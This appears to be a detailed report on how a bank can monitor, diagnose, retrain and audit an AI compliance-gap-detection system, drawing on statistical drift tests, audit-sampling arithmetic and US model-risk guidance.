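A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If a bank ran one such test on each of the 88 weekdays of the parallel run, using separate documents each day, it would expect about four false alarms and have a 99% chance of at least one.

Pooling each day's data with all earlier data before testing doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard statistical bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. Its error rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, but soon exceeded 10% when they checked after every new observation.

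A bank could divide a total error budget among all its checks. If it doesn't know how many there will be, it can give each check a smaller share than the last. Under one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas examine, a total budget of 5% would allow the first check a significance level of 3% and the 88th a level of about 0.0004%, at which only a very large shift would trigger an alarm.

Sequential tests are more efficient because they accumulate evidence over time. Many of them rely on a martingale, which is a quantity that neither rises nor falls on average if nothing has changed. It is easiest to understand as a bet. Suppose the system's normal error rate is 8%, and a gambler who starts with $1 bets that it has risen. Each time an expert checks an output, the gambler's money grows by a factor of 2.38 if the output is wrong and shrinks by a factor of 0.88 if it is right. At an error rate of 8%,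 these factors average exactly 1:

0.08 × 2.38 + 0.92 × 0.88 = 1.

The gambler then has no expected gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however often the bank checks. The bank can therefore check every day and raise an alarm when the money reaches $20. If the error rate rises to 20%, the money typically grows by about 7% per output and reaches $20 after about 42 checked outputs. If the rate rises only to 12%, this gambler tends to lose, so the bank would need smaller bets and more outputs.

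Podkopaev and Ramdas use related methods to calculate a lower bound on the current error rate that holds at all times. Their test raises an alarm only when this bound exceeds the highest plausible error rate in the reference data by more than a chosen tolerance, so harmless shifts do not trigger it. The test requires labels for at least some outputs, but they can arrive late.

A long good record can delay the alarm, because the test for gradual change uses the average error rate since monitoring began. If the system made errors in 8% of its first 5,000 outputs and 20% of later ones, the overall average would take another 1,000 outputs to pass 10%. A bank can start a new test every day to avoid this delay, but the guarantee against false alarms is then weaker. If each test has a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, false alarms will come at least 100 days apart on average.

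Sequential tests can also work without labels. Conformal test martingales are betting schemes based on how unusual each new document is compared with earlier ones. But Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that these tests react to any departure from the old pattern, harmful or not, and that the result depends heavily on how the tester defines "unusual".

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, 2024) describes a method meant to detect only harmful shifts. A second model is trained on old labelled cases to predict where the main model makes large errors, and the method then monitors how many new cases the second model marks as risky. The second model only has to rank most cases in roughly the right order, not predict the size of each error. For a compliance system, it might learn that errors are common in long Basel III duties with several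 cross-references.

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the second model doesn't start marking more cases that the main model gets right. An unfamiliar but simple drafting style could break that condition. The method may also miss kinds of error that don't appear in the old labelled cases.

In tests on artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues also used US census data, training models to predict people's incomes in one state in 2014 and applying them to other states and years. On this data, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The average alarm came about 430 cases after the shift began, which is less than a week's updates at the rate of the parallel run. If results for regulatory text were similar, an alarm would be worth investigating, but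 the absence of one would be only weak evidence that the system was still accurate.

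## From alarm to repair in production

During the parallel run, Guo and colleagues watched for shifts by tracking confidence on incoming documents, the embeddings of those documents, and the feedback that analysts entered in the review interface. An alarm went off when confidence fell more than two standard deviations below its rolling average over recent documents.

The alarm the builders describe most fully came from the Basel III amendment that nested conditions across several articles and made duties depend on the timing of events. Mean confidence on the affected documents was 0.62, compared with 0.84 overall. The monitoring dashboard flagged the drop within six hours, and the builders retrained the system on the new structure within 48. They say performance then returned to its earlier level, but they give no accuracy figures. The six hours probably run from when the system collected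 the amendment, since it normally collects new documents only once a night.

Over the four months, the builders detected three shifts. In response, they retrained twice, each time for about eight hours on two graphics processors, and changed the parser once to handle the SEC's new cross-reference format. The parser is the software that turns published files into text the system can use. Guo and colleagues don't report which signal they used to detect each shift, how many alarms were false or whether the monitor missed anything.

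### What the confidence rule would catch

A rule like this raises alarms even when nothing has changed. Suppose the monitor records the average confidence of each day's documents, and these readings are independent and normally distributed. A reading then falls more than two standard deviations below the mean about 2.3% of the time. Over the 123-day run, chance alone would produce about 2.8 alarms on average, and the probability of three or more would be slightly over one half.

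A team that counted every alarm as a shift could therefore report three shifts in a period that had none. The three shifts in the run were probably real, because the builders found something to repair each time.

The rule can also miss a real shift, because unaffected documents dilute the average. The run handled about 80 updates a day. If we assume that individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of 80 scores has a standard error of 0.1 / √80, or 0.011. If 5% of a day's documents, or four of them, score 0.22 lower than usual, like those affected by the Basel III amendment, the daily mean falls by 0.05 × 0.22 = 0.011. This is only one standard error, so the rule would give an alarm on about 15% of such days.

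Averaging over smaller groups makes the same four documents easier to notice. The group sizes below are invented.

| Documents averaged | Number per day | Affected | Fall in the mean | Standard error | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All updates | 80 | 4 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 15% |
| Basel III only | 20 | 4 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 49% |
| Basel III with several cross-references | 5 | 4 | 0.176 | 0.045 | 97% |

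Separate readings for the three frameworks would also produce more false alarms, about 8.4 in four months instead of 2.8. A stricter limit of 2.43 standard deviations would bring the total back to 2.8, and the chance of detecting the four Basel III documents would still be about 32%, twice that of the pooled reading. Monitoring by framework is therefore worthwhile, and monitoring by number of cross-references probably is too.

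A bank copying the rule would have to decide what "two standard deviations" refers to, because Guo and colleagues describe it in two slightly different ways. If the rolling mean has to fall by two standard deviations of the individual scores, or 0.2, about 91% of documents would have to score 0.22 lower before the alarm went off. If the rule applies to each document separately, it would flag about 58% of the affected documents, but also nearly two ordinary ones a day.

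Analyst feedback avoids dilution because one analyst can report one strange document. But it depends on analysts checking outputs, which they did far less by the end of the run. This signal therefore probably weakened, except where the institution required review.

### Errors made with high confidence

A drop in confidence reveals unfamiliar text only if the system is less confident in its answers about that text. The study of nested exceptions by Simpson and colleagues shows how a model can instead be consistently wrong. It used 225 scenarios about two UK immigration requirements, a fictional law on spacecraft crews and an insurance policy modelled on London market wording. It tested eight models, though not all of them in every area. Each model received the full rule and a set of facts, and had to decide whether the person or claim qualified.

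The strongest models answered all 43 scenarios about the English language requirement correctly, although that requirement can be met in several ways. The spacecraft law, which requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, was harder. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies. GPT-5.4 accepted this person in all three attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected them in all three.

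Because Opus 4.6 failed the same seven spacecraft scenarios every time, a vote among repeated answers would have produced the same errors. Prompting the model to evaluate each exemption independently reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four, but the model then wrongly accepted 20 people, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

Simpson and colleagues call these answers confident because the model repeated them. They did not measure confidence scores, so their study is direct evidence only against monitors that treat agreement between repeated answers as confidence. Most of Opus 4.6's failures had disappeared by April 2026.

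Other research suggests that the problem is more general. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning on and off, using five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. The probability of a match rose in all ten comparisons between the two modes. For the smaller model, it rose from 38% to 51% on one set of mathematics problems.

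Althoubi also found that a confidence signal can reverse direction. In the smaller model, a higher probability for the final answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when it was on. A bank that switched on a model's reasoning mode and kept the old confidence threshold could send analysts the wrong cases.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested four main types of error detector and found that all of them did much worse on errors that a model repeats every time. Althoubi gives figures for one type, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The probability that this detector scored a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one was 88% for errors that varied and 46%, slightly worse than guessing, for errors that did not.

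To find confident errors, a bank has to compare outputs with correct answers. It could keep a test set of questions about duties with nested exceptions, which experts have already answered, and run the system on them regularly. The set should include cases that produced high-scoring outputs, because a set built only from flagged outputs would leave out confident errors.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

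Different causes can produce the same fall in confidence, and the wrong repair can make the problem worse. If the parser drops a cross-reference and the builders retrain the model, the model learns from incomplete duties. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, distinguishes failures of the model's reasoning from failures in its input and in the surrounding software, and notes that developers often blame the model when another tool has failed.

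An analyst and an engineer can usually narrow down the cause by working through the system in order. They rerun old documents, compare the parsed text with the original publication, check the extracted duties, and check the judgement about the policy.

| Cause | What they would find | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changed software or model | Old documents now get different outputs | Return to the earlier version, or test the new one |
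| Parser fault | The parsed text omits or garbles part of the original | Fix the parser and process the documents again |
| New structure | The text is complete, but the extracted duties are wrong | Require review, then retrain |
| Changed meaning | The duties match the text, but the judgement follows an old definition or limit | Add the new provision, correct old labels and rerun affected policies |
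| Chance | Errors are no more common than usual | None |

To tell a parser fault from a new structure, the engineer corrects the parsed text by hand and runs the system on it again. If the output is now right, the model could handle the duty and the parser was at fault.

The parser fault in the run might not have lowered confidence, since a duty without its cross-references looks simpler than it is. The new format could even have raised the average score. A bank could therefore also monitor counts, such as the number of cross-references the parser finds per SEC document, and investigate sudden rises or drops.

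A change in meaning is the hardest cause to find this way, because every step may appear to have worked. The team has to check whether any provision that the duty depends on has changed, including provisions that aren't in the system.

### Choosing a repair

The quickest response is forced review, in which the bank has analysts check every output for the affected kind of text until the repair is ready. If four such documents arrive each day, reading them manually for two days takes about six hours at the speed that Guo and colleagues measured. Reviewing all Basel III updates over the same two days, at the invented rate of 20 a day, would take about 31 hours, so a precise diagnosis saves about 25 hours of work. The bank should also review similar documents that the system handled before the alarm.

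Retraining takes longer because the builders need correct answers for the new structure. Guo and colleagues don't say how many examples they used, but suppose the builders want 50 for training and 50 for testing. At 47 minutes each, labeling them would take about 78 hours, or six and a half hours for each of the 12 analysts in the run. Computing adds eight hours, so a repair within 48 hours is feasible, but only if most of the team stops other work.

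Retraining can also make a working model worse. When Guo and colleagues trained the largest version of their language model further on regulatory text, its F1 for gap detection fell from 86.3 to 81.7. The model had begun to produce familiar patterns instead of following chains of provisions. Each run cost about $2,800. Training a smaller model to imitate the large one, the method they finally adopted, cost about $420 and gave better results.

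If a rule has many exceptions, a bank could instead write it as code. In the system that Simpson and colleagues sell, a language model drafts the code from the legal text, experts test it, and a rule engine then applies it the same way every time. On 949 outside legal questions, a version that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract the facts was right 94.8% of the time, a modest gain over Sonnet 4.6 alone (91.8%) and Claude Opus 4.7 alone (92.6%). However, the engine will also apply a badly written rule consistently, and someone has to update the code when the law changes.

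### The delay before new provisions are linked

The system handles some new documents less well even when it is working normally, because the knowledge graph takes time to include them. After collecting documents each night, ComplianceNLP looks for links between each new provision and existing ones, searching only those within two links of provisions from the same article. It also recalculates embeddings in that neighbourhood and rebuilds its search index. An analyst can start an update at other times, and a fall in confidence can trigger one automatically.

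The system leaves a new provision out of the graph-based reordering until the next full update validates its links, and relies on text similarity in the meantime. With nightly updates, a document published just after one update should wait nearly 24 hours for the next. The reported 18-hour delay is therefore more plausibly a median than a maximum, in which case half of new provisions would wait longer.

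Guo and colleagues estimate that this fallback lowers F1 by 4.6 points, the amount the system lost in laboratory tests without the reordering. That is an average over all kinds of duty, so the loss could be larger for new amendments, which often depend on links to older texts. For full gaps, the loss was 5.4 points. An early prototype that used only embeddings reached an F1 of 72.3 at resolving cross-references, compared with 89.1 after the builders added the graph.

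The delay matters little for most rules, since firms usually have at least 30 days to implement them. A bank can treat the first result as provisional and rerun the analysis once the links are in place. An emergency SEC order may leave no time to rerun it, so an analyst should trace the order's references by hand. Guo and colleagues report that maintaining the graph also takes four to six hours of human review a week for uncertain links, and a model update every six to eight weeks.

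### Testing a repair on old and new cases

A repaired system has to handle the new text without losing accuracy on the old. Average accuracy can hide such losses. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. On one programming test, in each of five updates to openly available models, the new version failed at least 8% of the problems that the old version had solved.

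The invented results below show what a bank should look for after retraining.

| | 500 old cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right before retraining | 450 | 30 |
| Right after retraining | 455 | 44 |
| Newly right | 20 | 16 |
| Newly wrong | 15 | 2 |

Accuracy rose on both sets, with a large gain on the new structure. On the old cases, the update corrected 20 errors and introduced 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An expert should read all 15 new errors before the bank adopts the update, because one might concern a critical liquidity duty.

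*RADE* (2026) proposes testing each update on a permanent test set and a fresh set of shifted cases, and measuring the share of cases in the permanent set whose outcome changes between versions. If the only outcomes are "gap" and "no gap", the share for the old cases here is 35 of 500, or 7%. Calculating this share does not require correct answers, so a bank can also calculate it for recent unlabelled documents and send those whose outcome changed to analysts. The share excludes changes to the text of a gap report if the label stays the same.

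Changes to the search step need the same test. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined questions for which a keyword search had found a relevant passage among its top ten results. Newer search models missed the relevant passages for 2% to 6% of them. In one dataset, the answer went from right to wrong for 15% to 21% of the questions with missed passages, compared with 1% to 7% in matched samples of questions whose passages were still found. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that negative flips are most likely when developers add new categories to a classifier. A bank that extends its system to derivatives should therefore also retest the frameworks the system already covers.

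Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict which answers an update breaks. The new model's own confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measuring how far the old and new versions disagreed helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky cases back to the old version, which could be useful temporarily if a bank has kept that version and first tests the signal on its own cases.

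After a repair, analysts need a notice that identifies the kind of text and the dates affected, the outputs they need to check again and the results of the retest. Telling them only that the builders have retrained the system may raise their trust whether or not the repair worked, as Ulla and Commerford's experiment with auditors suggests. Until the new version has a track record on the affected text, analysts should check that text as closely as they did at the start.

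### When a supplier changes the model

A bank that rents a language model may not know when the model has changed and needs retesting. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered model names that include a version or date, but only five documented a way to stay on a fixed version. Two published a central list of which version each general model name currently refers to. None gave outsiders enough information to verify that the model they were using was the one described in its safety documents.

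Pinning the model version also doesn't prevent changes elsewhere in the service, such as in safety filters or in how the supplier routes requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites faults at Anthropic in 2025 that included routing errors affecting up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with no change to the interface customers used.

A cheap test can detect many such changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent a model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token of its reply. These vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages. In laboratory trials, it could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a test based on benchmark questions. The researchers monitored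 189 services for more than four months and found at least 36 likely changes.

The test needs probabilities that only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned. It also can't show whether the supplier changed the model or the hardware it runs on, or whether a change made the model better or worse at compliance work. A bank should therefore run its own test cases after an alarm.

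Chishti and colleagues propose a way to organize those cases. The bank first writes down what the system must do, then groups its tests by type of risk, and blocks an update if any group falls below its required score. Their trial ran 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Results were stable for database and login code but varied for structured data, which an overall score could have hidden. One function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. The trial was small and manual, and the researchers chose the pass marks by intuition.

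Pass marks are hard to set because a test set is only a sample. Suppose a bank requires 95 correct answers out of 100. A model that is right 95% of the time would fail this test about 38% of the time, and a model that is right only 90% of the time would pass about 6% of the time. Comparing the versions before and after the repair case by case is more informative, and a bank can add a short list of critical duties on which it accepts no new errors.

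Automatic grading makes such a gate cheaper but possibly much less reliable. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes software that removes a model from use when its score on any legal requirement falls below a minimum, and that requires human approval before a model first enters production. Small language models give the scores. On 49 cases with known answers, they agreed with the human annotations 52% to 69% of the time, and reordering the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. A bank that used such graders could block a good update or let a bad one through.

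Suppliers also withdraw models. Simpson and colleagues could not repeat their tests of GPT-5.3 in April 2026 because OpenAI had withdrawn the model since March. A bank can return to an earlier version only while the supplier still offers it, so the bank also needs a tested alternative or enough analysts to do the work manually.

Version records help a bank limit the damage from a fault that goes unnoticed for a while. For each output, the bank should store the date and the versions of the model, prompt, parser, knowledge graph and internal policy. If it discovers after ten days that one version misread nested conditions, about 800 updates will have passed through the system. Rereading them all would take more than 600 hours. If the records show that the faulty version processed only 40 updates with nested conditions, rereading those would take about 31 hours.

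## What can be measured once human review is reduced

Analysts also read the updates that the system had not flagged, which is the only reason Guo and colleagues knew it had missed 47 gaps. When a bank stops that second reading, it can no longer count misses or calculate recall. The parallel run's formula for recall would then give 100% every month, because nobody would be looking for misses. Capture-recapture also stops working, since it needs two lists.

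The bank can still calculate precision for the flags that analysts review, although that figure partly reflects the analysts' judgment. It can also run the shift tests that need no labels. An internal audit or a supervisor's examination may find gaps that the system missed, but probably long afterward.

### The planned phases and their costs

Guo and colleagues plan to reduce human review in two steps. Their monthly costs are as follows.

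| Stage | Human review | Software and computing | Analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual process alone | Everything | $0 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Parallel run | All outputs, alongside the manual process | $11,200 | $37,000 | $48,200 |
| Next phase, planned for the third quarter of 2026 | Less review of low-severity findings | $11,200 | $22,000 | $33,200 |
| Full production, planned for early 2027 | Critical and major findings only | $11,200 | $9,000 | $20,200 |

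The last two rows are projections. As of early December 2026, no results from the later phases appear to have been published, and Guo and colleagues list performance under reduced oversight as unverified. The analyst budget for the next phase is less than half the cost of the manual process, so it can't pay for a full second reading.

To guard against automation bias, they plan to audit a random 5% of "low-severity outputs". This probably means flagged gaps that the system rates as moderate or minor, since an update without a flag has no severity rating. Such an audit would help to measure precision. It might also reveal a critical gap that the system had rated as minor, though each such gap would have only a 5% chance of being selected. It would not find gaps in unflagged updates.

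### Why checking flags can't reveal misses

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that this limit applies to any filter that decides what people will read. Even if reviewers label every flagged item correctly, their labels would be the same whether none or all of the unflagged items were relevant. So without further assumptions, a method that uses only those labels can't rule out that every unflagged item is relevant. Putting an upper bound on the number of misses requires reading some of the unflagged items.

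*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example from economics, in which a language model labelled job postings as remote or not. The error in the study's estimate came almost entirely from remote postings that the model had missed. A researcher who checked only the postings labelled remote would have been satisfied, because those labels were almost always correct.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checks in US food benefits and shows how reading unflagged cases makes the process less dependent on the AI. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by also giving unflagged cases ordinary review. With perfect detection, the numbers were 21 and 27. In anti-money-laundering work, US examiners similarly test transactions below a bank's alert threshold as well as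 above it, according to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019).

### What a 5% audit of unflagged updates could detect

If each flag in the parallel run concerned a different update, 8,604 updates had no flag, or about 2,150 a month. The 47 known misses are 0.55% of these. A 5% sample of the unflagged updates would contain about 108 updates a month and, on average, 0.6 missed gaps.

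Auditors would find no missed gaps in 55% of months if the miss rate stayed the same, and would still find none in 17% of months if it tripled. Finding one missed gap in a month would also be weak evidence of a change, because that happens in about a third of months at the usual rate.

The table compares larger samples. It assumes that a blind reading takes 47 minutes, as in manual review, and costs about $23 an hour, the rate implied by the $45,000 manual budget. The alarm level is the smallest number of misses that would cause a false alarm in at most 5% of months.

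| Share of unflagged updates read | Updates a month | Analyst hours | Cost | Misses expected now | Misses expected if the rate triples | Alarm level | Chance of an alarm if the rate triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 108 | 85 | $2,000 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3 | 26% |
| 10% | 215 | 168 | $3,900 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4 | 47% |
| 20% | 430 | 337 | $7,900 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 6 | 71% |
| 100% | 2,151 | 1,685 | $39,300 | 11.8 | 35.3 | 19 | over 99% |

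A bank could instead pool three months of 5% samples, which raises the chance of an alarm to about 61%. But by then the system would have missed about 70 more gaps than usual.

A clean audit also proves less than it seems to. If auditors read *n* updates and find no misses, the bank can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When auditors find no misses in 108 updates, the upper limit on the miss rate is 2.7%. For 2,151 updates a month, that would be nearly 60 missed gaps, compared with about 282 that the system catches, so recall could be as low as 83%. If auditors found one miss, the limit would rise to 4.3%, and recall could be as low as 75%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, they would have to read 299 updates without finding a miss, or 598 to show that it is below 0.5%.

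Lawyers have had the same problem when they use software to select documents for a case. They call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. That margin is a worst case and would be narrower for a rate near 0.55%, but it applies to elusion, not recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately samples can measure recall.

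Auditors need a large sample even if they choose the updates cleverly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate the minimum for any method that makes no assumptions about where the misses are. To rule out 12 or more missed gaps a month, roughly the present number, auditors would have to read at least 160 unflagged updates on average, even if they used each result to choose the next update. With a simple random sample, they would have to read about 475 and find no missed gaps.

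### Reading more of the hard cases

A bank can probably find more misses by auditing more of the text where they are concentrated. Of the 47 known misses, 37 were in chains of Basel III amendments or implied duties in MiFID II. Suppose these two kinds of text make up 15% of unflagged updates, or 323 a month (Guo and colleagues don't report the real share). If auditors read 80 of these and 28 of the other 1,828, they would find about 2.3 misses a month, nearly four times as many as in a simple random sample of the same size.

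The bank then has to reweight the results, because the sample contains far more hard cases than the full set does:

estimated misses = sum over groups of (unflagged updates in group × misses found / updates read).

With two misses among the 80 hard cases and none among the others, the bank would estimate 323 × 2 / 80, or about eight misses a month. Without reweighting, it would estimate 2,151 × 2 / 108, or about 40.

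The weighted sample is good for detecting a problem in hard text, but it hardly improves the estimate of total misses. Its standard error is about 14 gaps, compared with 15 for the simple sample, because each ordinary update that auditors read stands for 65 others. Finding one miss in ordinary text would raise the estimate from eight to 73. The design also relies on the bank correctly identifying hard text. If the miss rate in ordinary text rose to 1%, total misses would more than double, but auditors would have only a 25% chance of finding any of the ordinary ones in a given month, compared with 60% using the simple sample.

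Another option is to read everything twice for a limited period, such as one month a year. This would cost about $39,000 and produce a fresh estimate of recall, though the same doubts about shared blind spots would apply. If this were the only check, a fault that began the following month would go undetected for most of a year. Adding a 5% sample in the other 11 months would bring the average cost to about $5,000 a month, a fifth of the $24,800 that Guo and colleagues expect to save in full production.

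### Keeping the audit informative

These calculations assume that auditors find every gap in the updates they read. If they find only 80%, a clean sample of 108 updates would be compatible with about 74 missed gaps a month and a recall of 79%.

Auditors are particularly likely to overlook gaps when they are very rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this effect in people who sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and taking a majority vote among several people made the result worse. In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Participants also sorted images with known answers and received feedback on them. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of these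 feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did, but they raised more false alarms.

Reading regulations is very different from looking at cells, but an audit in which one update in 180 contains a missed gap is an extreme case of the same problem. A bank could therefore mix the 108 random unflagged updates with, say, 50 flagged ones and 20 unflagged ones that scored close to the threshold. The extra 70 updates would take about 55 hours to review. Because the flagged ones include real gaps, the bank could measure how many the auditors catch, although these gaps are probably easier to find than the ones the system misses. The bank could also use the flagged updates to check precision where analysts no longer review flags.

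Auditors should not know an update's group, the system's answer, or any earlier decision. The bank would calculate the miss rate from the random unflagged updates alone, or from all the groups after reweighting them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A typical random sample of 100 contains two defects, so one oversight changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Deliberately including more defects makes that rate more stable but requires reweighting.

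A second language model is not yet a good substitute for the auditor. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models checking AI-written clinical notes were poor at noticing omissions. None of the five kinds of remedy tested, including different prompts and more votes, made detection good enough to use. In another study the paper cites, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients also missed most planted omissions, catching only a quarter to a third.

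The bank can use its version records to calculate a separate miss rate for each version. But with a new version every six to eight weeks, a 5% audit covers only 150 to 200 updates per version, fewer than the 299 needed to show a miss rate below 1%. Pooling several versions gives a larger sample, but the resulting average could hide a recent rise in the miss rate.

Audit results are also weaker evidence once the builders have used them to change the system. If auditors find three misses and the builders retrain the system to catch them, those three cases no longer provide evidence about how often the new version misses gaps, so it needs a new sample. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends logging who has seen each audit sample, and fixing the marking rules and sampling method before anyone sees the results.

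### The parallel run that never ends

A bank can also make the opposite mistake and keep both processes indefinitely. By Guo and colleagues' figures, this would cost $3,200 a month more than the manual process alone, and the bank would get none of the projected savings.

Sharma (2026), in *Uh-Oh, You Built a Compliance Automation Tool & Everybody Hates It*, argues that this is common. The article is a practitioner's opinion, based on running compliance programmes at large technology and financial companies, and it has no data on how often this happens. It mainly covers routine controls, such as checking that staff have the right access to computer systems, rather than the analysis of regulations.

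Sharma attributes the problem partly to control owners, the employees responsible for each control. Automation displaces the expertise they have built their professional identity on. They seldom object openly, but they ask to run their own process for "one more cycle", and months later they are still running it alongside the automated one. Auditors also contribute, because they developed their methods for documents that people had prepared. They may be able to tell from a system log that a review took place, but not whether the reviewer considered each case or just clicked "approve", so they ask for further evidence. This gives staff another reason to keep the manual process.

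Sharma proposes agreeing before launch on when the parallel run will end. The article gives the example of ending it after three consecutive cycles with no material discrepancies between the automated and manual outputs.

For gap detection, that rule's effect would depend heavily on cycle length. The system missed 14 critical or major gaps in the parallel run, or 3.5 a month. If those are the material discrepancies and they occur at random, the probability of a month without one is about 3%, so three in a row would practically never happen. With weekly cycles, the same system would pass after about 18 weeks on average, through luck alone. A useful rule therefore has to refer to error rates and the number of updates, not just to cycles.

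### What exit criteria would have to contain

The table compares proposed criteria with the published results of the parallel run. The limits are illustrative, since each bank has to decide how many missed gaps it can accept.

| What to measure | Illustrative limit | Result in the parallel run |
|---|---|---|
| All misses | 95% confident that they affect less than 1% of unflagged updates | Met for known misses (below 0.7%), but gaps that both processes missed are not included |
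| Critical misses | 95% confident that there is less than one a month | Not met: three in four months, which is compatible with up to 1.9 a month |
| Misses in hard text | A separate limit for each kind of text | Unknown, because the number of such updates is unpublished |
| Auditors' own accuracy | They find at least 80% of known gaps without the system's help | Not reported |
| Planned audit | At least a 70% chance of an alarm within a month if misses triple | Not met by a 5% audit, even one that covers unflagged updates |
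| Return to double reading | Six misses in a monthly sample of 430, or a confirmed harmful shift | No rule reported |

The limit on critical misses also sets a minimum length for the parallel run. Even if analysts found no critical misses, the bank would need three months of full double reading to be 95% confident that the rate was below one a month.

The bank should write down the limits before it sees the results, as Jarmak recommends for software releases, so that nobody can relax them for a favoured system or tighten them to keep the manual process. It should also set a date for the decision and name the person who will make it. Otherwise, a system that narrowly fails may stay in a parallel run by default.

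A bank can decide separately for each kind of text whether to reduce human review. Sharma reports that in most of the programmes described, about two-thirds of controls were suitable for full automation and the rest still needed some human oversight. A bank could similarly stop the second reading for simple SEC updates and continue it for Basel III amendment chains and implied MiFID II duties. If these last two kinds made up 15% of unflagged updates, reading all of them would cost about $5,900 a month and cover the kinds of text that contained 79% of the known misses. The bank would still need to read a random sample of the rest.

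## What financial supervisors say about monitoring and human review

US bank regulators leave each bank to decide how much human review is enough. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued joint guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC) on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering controls. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

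The guidance is not binding, and the agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. But they may act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. This matters for compliance systems because a gap the system misses can leave a bank breaking a rule.

### What the agencies recommend for models

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex method or system that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules.

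The agencies want scrutiny to match a model's importance, which depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on its output. They say models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally carry more risk than other models. A compliance system may therefore deserve close oversight even if it is cheap and has few users.

Ongoing monitoring means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, markets or the relevance of its data change. The agencies don't list changes in the law, but a new style of legal drafting would make old training data less relevant, so it seems to count as a change in data relevance. If performance declines, a bank may adjust the model, rebuild it or correct its output.

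Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. For compliance gaps, the recorded outcome is usually an analyst's decision, which the system's output may have influenced. A bank that presented confirmed precision as outcomes analysis would then partly be comparing the system's output with itself. Having experts read a sample without seeing the system's output would be closer to what the agencies describe.

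The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. The published results of the ComplianceNLP run come from the system's builders, who aren't independent, so the results don't count as effective challenge.

These principles also apply to products that a bank buys. The agencies recommend that banks validate these products, monitor them and compare their outputs with actual outcomes, even if the vendor withholds its code, data or methods.

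### A system that is partly covered

The agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions themselves) from the guidance because both are new and changing quickly. The principles still apply to other kinds of AI, so the guidance covers only part of a system that combines a classifier with a language model that writes text. The table is an interpretation of how the definitions apply to ComplianceNLP, not a ruling by the agencies.

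| Part of the system | Task | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Turns published files into text | Probably not, if it follows fixed rules |
| LEGAL-BERT | Extracts duties and gives confidence scores | Probably |
| Alignment score | Measures how closely a policy matches a duty | Probably |
| Llama 3 | Decides whether there is a gap and drafts the report | No |
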